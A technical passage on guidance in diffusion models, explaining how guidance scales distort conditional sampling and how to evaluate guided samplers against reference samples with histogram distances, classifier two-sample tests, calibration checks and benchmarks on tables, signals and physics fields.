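These results assume exact scores. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that, however small the score error, there are cases where a large enough scale sends nearly all samples outside the region the data occupy. A guided path first overshoots the edge of the class and later returns to it. Training data are sparse beyond the edge, so the network's score can be badly wrong there with almost no effect on the training loss, and this error can prevent the path from returning.

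*What does guidance do?* sampled from Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional ImageNet model with their noise-dependent classifier, using 25 DDIM steps and a range of scales, and measured how far the final pixel values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255. Large scales did push samples outside it. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows the visible effects in pictures of cars from a pretrained CIFAR-10 model with 40 steps. The pictures were often sharper at moderate scales than at scale 1. At scale 10 the colours were saturated and fine detail was gone, and at scale 20 blocks of colour hid much of the car.

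Guidance can fail in another way when a class has neighbours on both sides and so has no far edge. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) studies guidance towards the middle of three normal classes in a row, using finite DDIM steps. Beyond a certain scale, the middle peak splits in two. This is probably because strong guidance makes each step carry a sample past the centre, in which case smaller steps would help.

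### Does the error vanish in high dimensions?

Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* that examples with one or two dimensions are misleading about images, which have thousands. They study two normal classes with exact scores, where the distance between the class centres grows in proportion to the square root of the dimension d. In this setting, guidance at any fixed scale recovers the true conditional distribution as d grows. In their simulations with d = 200, the spread of the samples along the line between the classes was 1.00 without guidance, at γ = 2.5 and at γ = 21. With d = 5, it fell to 0.85 at γ = 2.5 and 0.83 at γ = 21, and the mean overshot.

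This happens because the classifier becomes nearly certain of the class early in sampling. For a typical noisy point from the right class, the guidance term is proportional to 1 − tanh(a²d). At a = 0.2, where the point is still 96% noise by variance, this factor is 0.80 for d = 5 and about 0.0000002 for d = 200. The second value is negligible even when multiplied by 21, so guidance acts only during a short early phase. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same exponential suppression for any fixed number of equally common classes.

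Three things limit how far this result reaches.

The proof is for the stochastic sampler, whose fresh noise removes the effect of the early push. The ODE adds no noise, so the effect remains. For the same two classes with variance 1, solving the guided ODE numerically at scale 3 gives samples that lie about one standard deviation too far from the other class, with a variance of about 0.4 instead of 1, no matter how large d is. The error affects only one of the d directions, so it would be hard to see in a picture but obvious in a histogram along that direction.

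High dimension alone does not help either. Suppose 200 rooms each have a thermometer that reads 2, with independent errors. The problem has 200 dimensions but splits into 200 copies of the Gaussian example, so at scale 3 every room's temperature still ends up distributed as N(2, 0.125) under the ODE and N(1.75, 0.194) under the SDE. Pavasovic and colleagues' classes are protected because the class can be identified from the noisy point almost at once, whereas a graded condition such as a measurement stays uncertain much longer.

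The number and arrangement of the classes should matter too. Guidance suppresses each competing class separately, so thousands of them can still matter together after the weight of each one has become negligible. Some classes are also very similar. A Pembroke corgi differs from a Cardigan corgi in far fewer ways than from a truck, and the classifier distinguishes the two breeds only late in sampling. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) analyses many classes in high dimensions and finds that samples crowd towards the edge only for "surface classes", those on the outside of the arrangement, which include both classes in the one-dimensional, two-class case.

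Evidence from real image models does not favour full recovery. Dhariwal and Nichol's images lost variety at scale 10, and Pavasovic and colleagues themselves show that standard guidance also reduces variety on ImageNet. They propose multiplying the guidance term by a power of its own length, so that it fades as the classifier becomes certain. This change would be unnecessary if real images already behaved like the limit. With d = 5, it raised the spread to 0.91 and 0.92.

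### Why people still use scales above 1

At scale 1, samples from trained models often match the condition poorly. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) gives this as the standard reason for amplifying guidance. Amplifying it usually improves image scores as well. For DiT-XL/2, a widely used image generator, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports an FID of 9.62 without extra guidance and 2.27 at scale 1.5.

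With exact scores, a larger scale can only move samples away from the conditional distribution. If it brings them closer to real images, it must be compensating for errors in the model. A network that has learned blurred boundaries between classes generates many in-between images, and stronger guidance removes them. Zhao and Schwing describe how a high scale moves the paths away from regions where classes are entangled. Stronger guidance also removes genuine borderline cases.

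Li and Jiao (2025) prove in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* that, for almost any data, a scale above 1 with the stochastic sampler lowers the average of 1/p(y | x) over the finished samples. Because a reciprocal is largest for small probabilities, this mostly means fewer samples that clearly fail the condition. But in their tests on a simple mixture and on 20,000 ImageNet images, at every scale they tried, some samples still had a lower classifier probability with guidance than without it. A follow-up, *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025), reports the same pattern.

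Under p(x | y), the average of 1/p(y | x) is 1/p(y). A lower average is therefore an error for someone who wants the conditional distribution, although Li and Jiao treat it as better quality. In the hospital example, 24% of all patients return. Among returning patients, a quarter are smokers, with a return probability of 0.6, and the rest have a return probability of 0.2, so the average is 0.25/0.6 + 0.75/0.2 = 4.17, which is 1/0.24. Doubling the share of smokers to a half lowers the average to 3.33, which would count as better quality by Li and Jiao's measure even though the share of smokers is now wrong.

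People who value clear examples may accept some departure from the conditional distribution. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) works out how large that departure has to be, measuring it by the KL divergence from the conditional distribution and measuring the gain by the rise in the average log probability of the condition. For any given divergence, the tilted distribution has the largest possible gain. Along the family of tilted distributions, a small increase in gain at scale γ adds γ − 1 times as much divergence. Near scale 1 the gain adds almost no divergence, which helps to explain why a little extra guidance is so popular, but each further unit of gain adds steadily more divergence as the scale rises.

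Samplers that simply scale the guidance term produce a larger divergence than necessary for the gain they achieve. In the Gaussian example at scale 3, the ODE gains 0.69 with a divergence of 1.32, while the tilted distribution with the same gain has a divergence of 1.11. Metzer and colleagues find that standard guidance also falls short of the best trade-off on several large image models, although they can only estimate the limit there because their theory assumes exact networks. Methods that sample the tilted distribution properly need extra computation.

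### Choosing a scale for the conditional distribution

Someone who wants samples from p(x | y) should start at scale 1 and treat any need for another value as a symptom.

The most common mistake is to raise the scale because the classifier isn't confident about the finished samples. For a graded condition, the classifier shouldn't be confident even if the samples are correct. In a perfect set of returning patients, 25% are smokers with a predicted return probability of 0.6 and 75% are nonsmokers with a probability of 0.2, so the average is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30. A user who raises the scale until the average reaches 0.5 ends up with mostly smokers. For a hard rule, nearly every sample should pass at scale 1. If many fail, the classifier is weak at some noise levels, the last sampling steps are too coarse, or the diffusion model's score is wrong, and a larger scale would hide the cause.

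Small increases in the guidance scale also distort the distribution. In the Gaussian example, a scale of 1.5, which is considered mild in image generation, raises the share of rooms more than two degrees above the usual temperature from 8% to 12% with the SDE and 14% with the ODE. If some amplification is unavoidable, the SDE distorts less in this example.

A scale other than 1 is justified when it cancels a known error. If a classifier's gradient is 20% too small at every noise level, a scale of 1.25 restores the exact guidance term, so the effective γ is still 1. Few errors are this uniform. The posterior-mean approximation, for example, makes guidance too strong mainly at high noise. In the Gaussian example, lowering the scale to 0.69 moves the ODE's result from N(1.45, 0.37) to N(1.11, 0.50), which has the right variance but a mean that is still too high, and no single scale corrects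 both.

As a rule of thumb for choosing larger scales, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest the largest value at which the sampling paths don't swing out beyond the data and come back. Where that test doesn't suit the data, they suggest the largest scale at which the finished samples stay inside the range of the data. Both rules are meant to produce clean, convincing samples, but they don't limit how far the proportions within a class may drift, so they are unsuitable for generating forecasts or patient records.

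A user can check the guidance scale by running the sampler at, say, 0.8, 1 and 1.25 and comparing each result with a correct sample. If 1.25 matches best, the guidance term is probably too weak at some noise level, and the same scale may be wrong for another condition. The direct remedy is to measure the guidance term at each noise level and correct it there.

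## Building a reference sample and comparing against it

To judge a guided sampler, we need to compare its output with correct samples. Many users only check whether the finished samples meet the condition, because the clean classifier can measure that directly, but this check can rank samplers in reverse order of accuracy.

### Why meeting the condition proves little

In the Gaussian example, the squared distance from the thermometer reading, (x − 2)², measures how far a sample is from meeting the condition. Correct samples follow N(1, 0.5), so their average squared distance is (1 − 2)² + 0.5 = 1.5. A lower average means the samples agree with the reading more closely than they should. The table lists this average and the histogram distance from N(1, 0.5), which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for disjoint ones.

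| Sampler | Output | Mean of (x − 2)² | Histogram distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | N(0, 1) | 5.00 | 0.46 |
| Exact guidance | N(1, 0.5) | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Posterior-mean approximation, SDE | N(1.26, 0.43) | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Posterior-mean approximation, ODE | N(1.45, 0.37) | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Guidance scale 3, ODE | N(2, 0.125) | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Clean gradient at full strength, ODE | N(1.98, 0.0001) | 0.00 | 0.98 |

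The clean-gradient sampler has the best average but the worst distribution, because nearly all its samples are almost equal to the thermometer reading. Even unguided samples, which are generated without the reading, are closer to the true distribution. Comparing the average with 1.5 instead of 0 would be better but still not enough, because a sampler that returned 0.78 every time would also average 1.5.

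### Sources of correct samples

Rejection sampling is the simplest trusted method. It needs only the unconditional model and the clean classifier:

1. Draw a point x from the unconditional model.
2. Divide the classifier's value at x by the largest value it can take for any point.
3. Keep x with a probability equal to the result, and otherwise discard it.

The procedure draws points near x in proportion to p(x) and keeps them in proportion to p(y | x), so the kept points follow p(x | y) exactly. With a hard rule, it keeps only the points that pass. In the Gaussian example, the weight exp(−(x − 2)²/2) never exceeds 1, so step 2 changes nothing. A draw of 2 is always kept, a draw of 1 is kept 61% of the time, and a draw of −1 is kept about 1% of the time. Overall, e⁻¹/√2 ≈ 26% of draws are kept, so 5,000 reference points take about 19,000 draws.

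With a graded condition, keeping every draw and weighting it by the classifier's value w is more efficient than rejecting some draws. The effective sample size of 1,000 weighted draws here is about 440 by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², whereas rejection leaves 260 independent draws.

The number of draws needed depends on how rare the condition is. For one rule on a table of wine measurements, Scassola and colleagues kept only 1.67% of the draws, so 5,000 reference points would take about 300,000 draws. That is practical with a small model for tables but usually not with an image model. Adding measurements also makes a condition rarer. If ten rooms each have a thermometer reading 2, only about one draw in 700,000 is kept. *Function-Space Decoupled Diffusion for Forward and Inverse Modeling in Carbon Capture* (2026) describes a reference built from 2 million simulated rock formations, with a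 neural network in place of the slow physical simulator.

If too few draws survive, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is an alternative. It starts at some point, proposes small random changes, and accepts or rejects each one so that in the long run it visits points in proportion to the target density. Most versions need a formula for that density, at least up to a constant, so they suit test problems better than trained diffusion models. Like Langevin steps, a chain can get stuck in one group of the data. Starting several chains far apart and checking that they agree catches many such cases. The Markov chain in Geyfman and colleagues' tests did slightly worse than their best guided sampler, so a chain needs checking before it can serve as the reference.

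A toy problem with a known answer needs no reference sampler. Running the real sampling code on the Gaussian example catches wrong signs, missing factors and schedules that stop too early, but passing this test is weaker evidence that the sampler works on harder data. In *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) point out that the usual test problems, mixtures of normal distributions, lack the extreme values common in asset returns and images, so they can make a sampler look better than it is.

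The remaining source is held-out real data that meet the condition. A rejection sample comes from the unconditional model and shares its errors, so comparing against it tests only the guidance. Comparing against held-out data also tests the unconditional model. With the hospital model that generates too few smokers, exact guidance and rejection sampling would both give about 14% smokers among returning patients, so comparing them would show no error. Held-out records would show the true 25%.

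Comparing the guided samples with both the rejection sample and the real data shows where an error comes from. The histogram distance from the guided samples to the real data is at most their distance to the rejection sample plus the rejection sample's distance to the real data. If the rejection sample is far from the real data, better guidance won't help much. Scassola and colleagues tested guided epidemic curves against the simulator that had produced the training data, so their distances for those curves include the diffusion model's own errors.

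A rejection sample also inherits errors from the numerical steps. As shown earlier, ten DDIM steps without guidance produce roughly N(0, 0.73) instead of N(0, 1). Rejection sampling from that output gives N(0.84, 0.42) instead of N(1, 0.5). The reference should therefore use many more steps than the sampler under test.

### Comparing one quantity at a time

To compute the histogram distance for one column of a table, cut the column's range into bins and find the share of each sample that falls in each bin. With uᵢ and vᵢ for the shares in bin i,

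D = ½ Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

This is the share of samples that would have to change bins to make the histograms match. For the posterior-mean sampler under the ODE, 27 of every 100 temperatures would have to move. The values in the table above are for infinitely narrow bins. Wider bins give slightly lower values because differences inside a bin cancel.

The histogram distance doesn't depend on how far a sample is from the right bin, so a temperature that is off by one bin counts as much as one at the far end of the range.

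Even two correct samples have different histograms, by chance. The distance between two independent reference samples is the noise floor, and a guided sampler can't be expected to score below it. For two samples of n points each and B equally full bins, it is about

√((B − 1)/(πn))

With 20 bins, the noise floor is about 0.25 for 100 points, 0.11 for 500 and 0.035 for 5,000. At 100 points, two correct samples therefore differ almost as much as the posterior-mean distribution differs from the true one. Halving the floor takes four times as many points in both samples. Enlarging only the reference lowers the floor by at most a factor of √2.

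Scassola and colleagues measured the floor directly by drawing two rejection samples of 5,000 wines. The median distance across the columns was about 0.05, which is what the formula gives for about 40 equally full bins. Measuring is safer than using the formula because real bins are not equally full. It is best to draw several pairs of reference samples, each the same size as the guided sample, and see how much their distances vary. In a table with many columns, the largest distance will be high partly by chance, so it should be compared with the largest distance between two reference samples.

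### Comparing whole records

Shuffling each column of a correct table independently would leave every histogram distance at zero, but could produce rows such as a five-year-old with grandchildren. This kind of error can be detected by computing the correlation between every pair of columns in both samples, then averaging the absolute differences. For two unrelated columns, correlations from independent samples of 5,000 typically differ by about 0.02 by chance.

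Correlation only measures straight-line relations. Electricity demand may be high on cold days and on hot ones, and low in between, so its correlation with temperature can be close to zero. A sampler that lost this relation entirely would still pass a check that compares only correlations.

The classifier two-sample test (C2ST), which Geyfman and colleagues used to score their samplers, can in principle find any kind of difference between the reference and guided samples. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. You label the reference points 0 and the guided points 1, shuffle them, and set some aside. You then train a classifier on the rest to tell the two samples apart, and measure its accuracy on the points you set aside. This classifier is separate from the one that guides the sampler.

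The best classifier has an accuracy of ½ + D/2, where D is the total variation distance, which is the histogram distance with infinitely narrow bins. In the Gaussian example, the best classifier labels every temperature between 1.10 and 4.30 as guided. It correctly identifies 72% of the posterior-mean samples and 56% of the correct samples, for an accuracy of 64%.

Conversely, as *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) explains, a classifier with accuracy A shows that the total variation distance is at least 2A − 1, apart from sampling noise. The distance may be larger, because a better classifier may exist, so an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier is weak. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) show in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* that the test can wrongly return 50% when there are too few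 samples or the network is badly chosen.

Small errors in many columns add up, so a table can look fine column by column and still fail this test. Suppose a table has 64 independent, normally distributed columns and the guided samples have 26% too little variance in each, as the posterior-mean sampler does in the Gaussian example. The best classifier is right 54% of the time when it sees one column and 80% of the time when it sees all 64.

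When the two distributions are equal, the accuracy on n test points varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 points. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test, 100 test points detect a true accuracy of 64% in about 87% of attempts, at the usual 5% rate of false alarms. Detecting a true accuracy of 51% in 80% of attempts takes about 15,000 test points. More test points do not remove the variation between training runs, so *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs. Accuracy also treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. *L-C2ST* (2023) describes a more sensitive variant that replaces accuracy with the average squared difference between the predicted probability and one half.

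The test also helps find the cause of an error. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the points the classifier labels most confidently, because these show where the distributions differ.

Other distances need no training. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance between two samples of equal size is the average gap after sorting both and pairing the smallest with the smallest, and so on. For the posterior-mean sampler it is 0.45 degrees, which is easier to interpret than an accuracy. The sliced Wasserstein distance extends this to many columns by projecting the records onto random directions and averaging the one-dimensional results. It can miss an error confined to a few columns. If one column out of 64 is shifted, the shift along a typical random direction is only about a tenth as large.

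Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function, usually one that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points get farther apart. It adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. For most common similarity functions, the result is zero only when the distributions are equal, but its sensitivity to differences depends on how quickly the similarity falls with distance.

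Bischoff and colleagues found that different distances can give different results on the same samples, and recommend using several. They also cover FID, the score for images. For a table, it makes sense to start with histograms and correlations to see which columns are wrong, then run a classifier test to find problems those checks missed.

### Checking many conditions at once

All these comparisons need many correct samples for one condition. A hospital scanner produces new measurements for each patient, so the sampler must work for thousands of conditions, and each patient has only one true image.

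Simulation-based calibration needs only one true point per condition. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes the procedure, which is to draw a true point from the prior (here the unconditional distribution), simulate a measurement of it, run the sampler on that measurement, rank the true point among the samples, and repeat this for many true points. Given the measurement, the true point is itself a draw from p(x | y), so if the sampler is correct, the true point and the samples have the same distribution and every rank is equally likely. A coverage test uses the same idea to check that a region containing 90% of the samples contains the true point 90% of the time.

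The procedure takes a lot of computation because the simulations are nested, as *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains. Every simulated measurement needs its own set of guided samples. With 1,000 measurements, an estimated coverage of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

In the Gaussian example, we can draw temperatures from N(0, 1), add thermometer error of variance 1, and run the posterior-mean sampler under the ODE. The sampler's central 90% intervals contain the true temperature only 80% of the time. Coverage falls from 84% at a reading of 0 to 76% at 2 and 55% at 4. The average can hide poor results for unusual conditions, which may be the ones the user cares about most.

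An unguided sampler can also get a good result, even though it draws from N(0, 1) whatever the thermometer reads. The true temperatures follow N(0, 1) too, so its 90% intervals contain 90% of them and all the ranks are equally likely. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that the quantity being ranked determines which wrong distributions pass. Ranking the squared distance between the temperature and its reading would show that the unguided sampler is wrong, because that distance averages 1 for the true temperatures and 3 for the samples.

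Standard calibration also ranks each column separately, so it can miss errors in how the columns relate. *CoLT* (Chen, Bansal and Scott, 2025) compares whole records instead. For each condition, it picks a centre point and finds the share of samples that are closer to that centre than the true point is. If the sampler is correct, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the centre. An earlier test, TARP, picks the centres from a fixed distribution, and its results depend heavily on that choice. CoLT trains one network to find the centres where the shares are least uniform and another to learn how to measure distance.

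In one test, Chen and colleagues drew samples from a thin, tree-shaped distribution in the plane and added slight noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.015, CoLT detected the error in 88% of attempts, and the classifier test never did. At 0.04, CoLT always detected the error, and the classifier test did so in 6.5% of attempts. The classifier test had only one true point per condition, which does not suit it. They also note that CoLT may miss real errors if its networks are too small or badly trained.

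### Two benchmarks of guided samplers

Zach and colleagues built a benchmark around signals for which correct samples are easy to produce. Each signal has 64 points and is the running total of random jumps. The jumps come from six distributions, including a normal one, one where most jumps are zero and several that produce extreme values. The benchmark uses four kinds of noisy measurement: the signal itself, a blurred version, the signal with about 60% of its points missing, and an incomplete set of its frequencies.

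The correct samples come from a Gibbs sampler, an MCMC method that redraws one group of variables at a time given all the others. Extra variables make each draw simple. For each measurement, Zach and colleagues discarded the first 100,000 rounds and kept the next 200,000.

They also used the Gibbs sampler to estimate the average clean signal behind each noisy one, which is what a diffusion model's network learns to predict. They ran each guided method once with a trained network and once with this nearly exact estimate in its place. An error that remains with the estimate can't come from the trained network.

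The comparison covered diffusion posterior sampling, DiffPIR and DPnP. Diffusion posterior sampling uses the posterior-mean approximation. DiffPIR pulls the average clean signal towards the measurement at every step. DPnP alternates between drawing a random clean signal and randomly adjusting it to fit the measurement.

For each measurement, the coverage test finds the true density value that 90% of a method's 50 samples exceed, then checks whether the original signal's true density exceeds it too. Over 1,000 signals, this should happen 90% of the time. The table shows the results for blurred signals, using the nearly exact replacement for the network.

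| Method | Normal jumps | Laplace jumps | Mostly zero jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampler | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DiffPIR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DPnP | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

None of the guided samplers was calibrated in these tests or in the benchmark as a whole. A coverage of 0 means the samples are packed too closely around the most likely signals. A coverage of 1 is no better, because a method can achieve it by returning signals so improbable that the original always has a higher density. With normal and Laplace jumps, the trained network gave almost the same coverage as the replacement, so the diffusion model's errors can't be the main cause of the miscalibration.

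The averages of the samples looked much better. For blurred signals with normal jumps, the average of the diffusion posterior samples had a squared error about 3% higher than the best possible. This method would therefore have looked nearly perfect on a test that scores a single reconstruction.

The zeros in the table may overstate the underlying error, because density-based coverage is a severe test in many dimensions. If normally distributed samples have the right centre but 26% too little variance in every direction, coverage is 84% in one dimension but only about a third in 64. With half the correct variance, it is close to zero in 64 dimensions. Zach and colleagues also tuned each method to minimise the error of its average, which doesn't reward a correct spread, so tuning for coverage might have given better figures.

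*PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight methods on larger problems from physics, with unknown fields of at least 64 × 64 grid points. (An unrelated 2026 benchmark for language models has the same name.) The tasks are to infer the permeability of a porous material from pressure sensors, the source behind a measured potential, the rock around a carbon dioxide well, and the structure of a cloudy material from the light it scatters. Four of the methods are guided diffusion samplers, and the others include ES-MDA, an established statistical method from reservoir engineering.

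The references come from rejection sampling and similar methods. For carbon storage, the sampling kept about 26,000 of the 2 million candidate formations (1.3%). The candidates come from the simulated prior, not from a trained diffusion model, so each method's score includes the errors of its own model.

Yao and colleagues compared the mean and standard deviation at each grid point with those of the reference sample. In every task, the same method was best on both. The table gives its relative errors.

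| Task | Best method | Error of the mean | Error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous material | DDIS, guided diffusion | 6% | 41% |
| Source recovery | DDIS, guided diffusion | 14% | 31% |
| Carbon storage | FunDPS, guided diffusion | 14% | 30% |
| Light scattering | ES-MDA, no diffusion | 13% | 20% |

Error maps for the first two tasks show that the guided samplers mostly underestimated the spread. An accurate mean also did not guarantee an accurate distribution. In the light-scattering task, a neural network that makes random predictions had a slightly smaller mean error than FunDPS (0.155 against 0.161), but its standard deviation was off by 85%, compared with 29% for FunDPS. The fields the network produced were visibly too smooth.

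Yao and colleagues also varied the guidance weight for FunDPS on source recovery. The best weight rose as the measurements became more precise, as Bayes' rule predicts. However, the weight that gave the best standard deviation was often much smaller than the one that gave the best mean, so no single weight got both right. The posterior-mean approximation in the Gaussian example had the same problem.

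Another experiment changed only the diffusion model's training data. When the training fields covered a wider range of smoothness, the error against a single reference field fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the MMD from the whole reference sample rose from 0.27 to 0.37. Choosing between the models by reconstruction error would therefore have selected the one whose samples were further from the reference distribution.

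These numbers can be trusted only so far, because each reference consists of only 100 fields with unequal weights. Even a perfect sampler would show an error of at least about 7% in the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues scored the same outputs against two independent references, and the scores differed by less than 8%, except those for the frequency spectrum, which differed by up to 13%. This shows that the scores are stable, but not what a perfect sampler would score. Scoring one reference against the other would have given that noise floor.

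The weight formulas in the benchmark's appendix divide the squared mismatch with the measurements by the number of measurements, which is 128 in three of the tasks. In those tasks, this gives the likelihood for independent errors √128, or about 11, times as large as the stated ones. The reference distributions are therefore wider than the stated errors imply, which may explain some of the guided samplers' apparent lack of spread.

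## Checks on tables and time series

A diffusion model for a table is usually small enough to generate hundreds of thousands of rows, so rejection sampling can supply a reference even for a rare condition. Time series are harder to check because a forecast usually has only one real outcome to compare with, and a curve can have the wrong shape even if each hourly value looks plausible on its own.

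### A compound rule on a table of wines

Scassola and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a table of white wines with 11 measurements each. They then used their faded-in clean gradient to guide it towards a rule with three parts:

- fixed acidity between 5 and 6, or between 8 and 9
- alcohol of at least 11
- citric acid of at least 0.5 if residual sugar is 5 or less

Rejection sampling accepted only 1.67% of the model's wines. The median histogram distance across the columns between 5,000 guided wines and 5,000 rejection samples was about 0.1, against a noise floor of 0.05, so chance explains only part of it. The largest distances were 0.15 for residual sugar and 0.13 for citric acid, the two columns that the third part of the rule links. Sulphates came next at 0.12, although they are not in the rule, so checking only the columns in the rule isn't enough.

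Fixed acidity was the column most likely to go wrong, because the rule splits it into two separate ranges and Langevin steps rarely move samples from one range to the other. Its distance was 0.05, no larger than chance would produce. The shares of wines in the two ranges were therefore accurate to within about five percentage points.

The rule held for 86% of the guided wines and 92% of the rejection samples. The correct figure is 92%, because both methods target the soft version of the rule, which lets some wines fall just outside the limits. The soft rule doesn't explain the six-point gap, which means that at least about 6% of the guided wines are in the wrong place.

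Agreement was better for a simpler rule, which required the first wine in a pair to have over one point more alcohol than the second. Guidance raised the share of pairs satisfying the rule from 27% to 99%. The average histogram distance for guided pairs was 0.06 for each wine, close to the floor.

On Adult, a census table with 5 numerical and 10 categorical columns, the rule was "aged 40 or over, and either not white or with a master's degree". Rejection sampling accepted 1.73% of rows. Every guided row met the rule, the median distance was about 0.05, and the maximum was 0.13. These distances are harder to interpret than those for wine because the noise floor depends on the type of column. With 5,000 rows in each sample, the floor is about 0.05 for a numerical column cut into 40 bins with equal counts, but only 0.008 for a column with two equally common categories, so a distance of 0.05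 is excellent for the numerical column but poor for the two-category one.

### The comparison with universal guidance

Scassola and colleagues also ran universal guidance on the wine rule. Its distance averaged 0.29 across columns and reached 0.85 in the worst one, where 85 of every 100 wines would have to change bins. Their own method averaged 0.10, with a maximum of 0.15.

The full results show which part of universal guidance caused the problem. The method's three parts are the forward step (the posterior-mean approximation), the backward search, and self-recurrence, which adds noise back and repeats each sampling step. The table gives the average and largest distances for the wine dataset, and all the methods use the same diffusion model.

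| Guidance | Without Langevin steps | With Langevin steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scassola and colleagues' clean gradient | 0.10, largest 0.21 | 0.13, largest 0.22 |
| Forward step | 0.12, largest 0.26 | 0.13, largest 0.23 |
| Forward and backward steps | 0.24, largest 0.83 | 0.14, largest 0.30 |
| All three parts | 0.29, largest 0.85 | 0.17, largest 0.38 |

The forward step alone did about as well as the paper's own method. The large errors appeared with the backward search added, as expected, because that search optimises each sample instead of drawing it at random. Langevin steps removed much of that error.

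The headline comparison is also uneven. The 0.10 and 0.15 came from a diffusion model trained with a different loss and guided by a steeper rule, and they include 4,000 Langevin steps, while the universal guidance figures include none. On the model in the table, 2,000 Langevin steps raised the average distance of the clean-gradient method from 0.10 to 0.13. Those steps use the score at almost zero noise, and if it is inaccurate there, they can make a good sample worse.

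### Right columns, wrong records

Like the shuffled table earlier, a guided sample can match every column's histogram but get the relationships between columns wrong. Suppose that 25 of 100 returning hospital patients smoke, 40 are over 65, and 5 are both. A sampler that gets both shares right but treats smoking and age as unrelated produces 10 older smokers. Both single-column distances are zero, but a clinic for older smokers that relied on the sample would prepare for twice as many patients as it will see.

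A histogram over pairs of values reveals this error. The correct shares of the four combinations of smoking and age are 5%, 20%, 35% and 40%, but the sampler gives 10%, 15%, 30% and 45%, a distance of 0.10. The bins need to be coarse because the distance produced by sampling noise alone rises with the number of cells. With 5,000 rows, it is about 0.04 for a 5 by 5 grid and 0.16 for a 20 by 20 grid.

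Correlations are less noisy. In the wine experiment, the guided and reference correlations differed by 0.07 on average, several times the difference expected by chance. Some scores, such as the widely used Trend score, make such a gap look small. Trend subtracts half the correlation error from 1, so an error of 0.07 would give a score of 0.965.

Rules of the form "A or B" are especially likely to distort the relations between columns, because a sampler can satisfy them through one branch far too often. *HARPOON* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guides a table model by alternating ordinary denoising steps with gradient steps, where the gradient is computed at the average clean row. The paper compares this method with DiffPuter, a diffusion model for filling in missing values, and GReaT, which is based on a language model. Fidelity measures how well the generated rows match the region where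 most real rows lie, and 1 is best. Usefulness is the score, on real data, of a classifier trained on the generated rows. The table shows the results on the Default data for a rule that required a value within a range in one column or a category in another.

| Method | Rows breaking the rule | Fidelity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARPOON | 4% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| DiffPuter | 23% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
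| GReaT | 24% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The method that broke the rule least often had the lowest fidelity. Shankar and colleagues suggest that the gradient may favour one branch of the rule. A user can test this by comparing each branch's share of rows with its share in the reference. The usefulness score hardly changed, so a user would not have noticed the problem from it.

A sampler can also have high fidelity while largely ignoring the condition. On the Adult dataset, under a rule that only required a range, 84% of GReaT's rows broke the rule, compared with 3% of HARPOON's, but both methods had a fidelity of 0.92. The fidelity score therefore has to be reported with the violation rate.

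### Rare groups

An average over all rows can hide errors in a small group. If 1% of patients have a rare illness and the sampler gets every one of their records wrong, no column's histogram distance rises by more than 0.01.

In *DiffLTM*, Bhatt, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose scores that give small groups more weight. They group the rows by each value of each column, compare the generated and real rows within each group, and average over the groups, so a group of 500 rows counts as much as one of 500,000. A second version keeps only the groups that each make up less than 5% of the table. The next table shows the scores of three models without guidance on a US survey of health-insurance coverage with 5.9 million rows. A score of 100 means identical distributions.

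| Model | Single columns | Within all groups | Within rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffLTM | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| TabDiff | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| TabCascade | 98.0 | 93.1 | 82.7 |

On single columns, TabCascade trails the others by less than two points. Within rare groups it trails by 15 points, and its score there varied by about four points between training runs. Chance can't explain the gap, because the other two models reached 98 on the same groups. Guidance towards a rare condition depends on how well the unconditional model generates these rows, so that model's score on rare groups is worth measuring before adding guidance.

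Bhatt and colleagues then tested conditional generation on 50 conditions of each of three types: fixed values, ranges, and limits on a weighted sum of columns. Each condition covered at least 100 real test rows. They plotted fidelity against rarity, which shows where a method starts to fail. They kept all generated rows in the comparison, including those that broke the condition. Discarding those rows would have tested the sampler combined with a filter, rather than the sampler alone.

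They also computed an ideal score for each condition, which is the noise floor expressed as a score, by comparing real test rows with an equal number of real training rows. Their particle sampler, which runs many samples in parallel and copies the promising ones, was tested on four curved conditions on a table of wages. One was an hourly wage between 60 and 90 dollars, which 3.6% of rows meet. The sampler's score there was close to perfect, at 96.7 against an ideal of 98.7, even though its average distance was 0.033 and the floor was 0.013. Across the four conditions, the distance was 2.6 to 3.5 times the floor.

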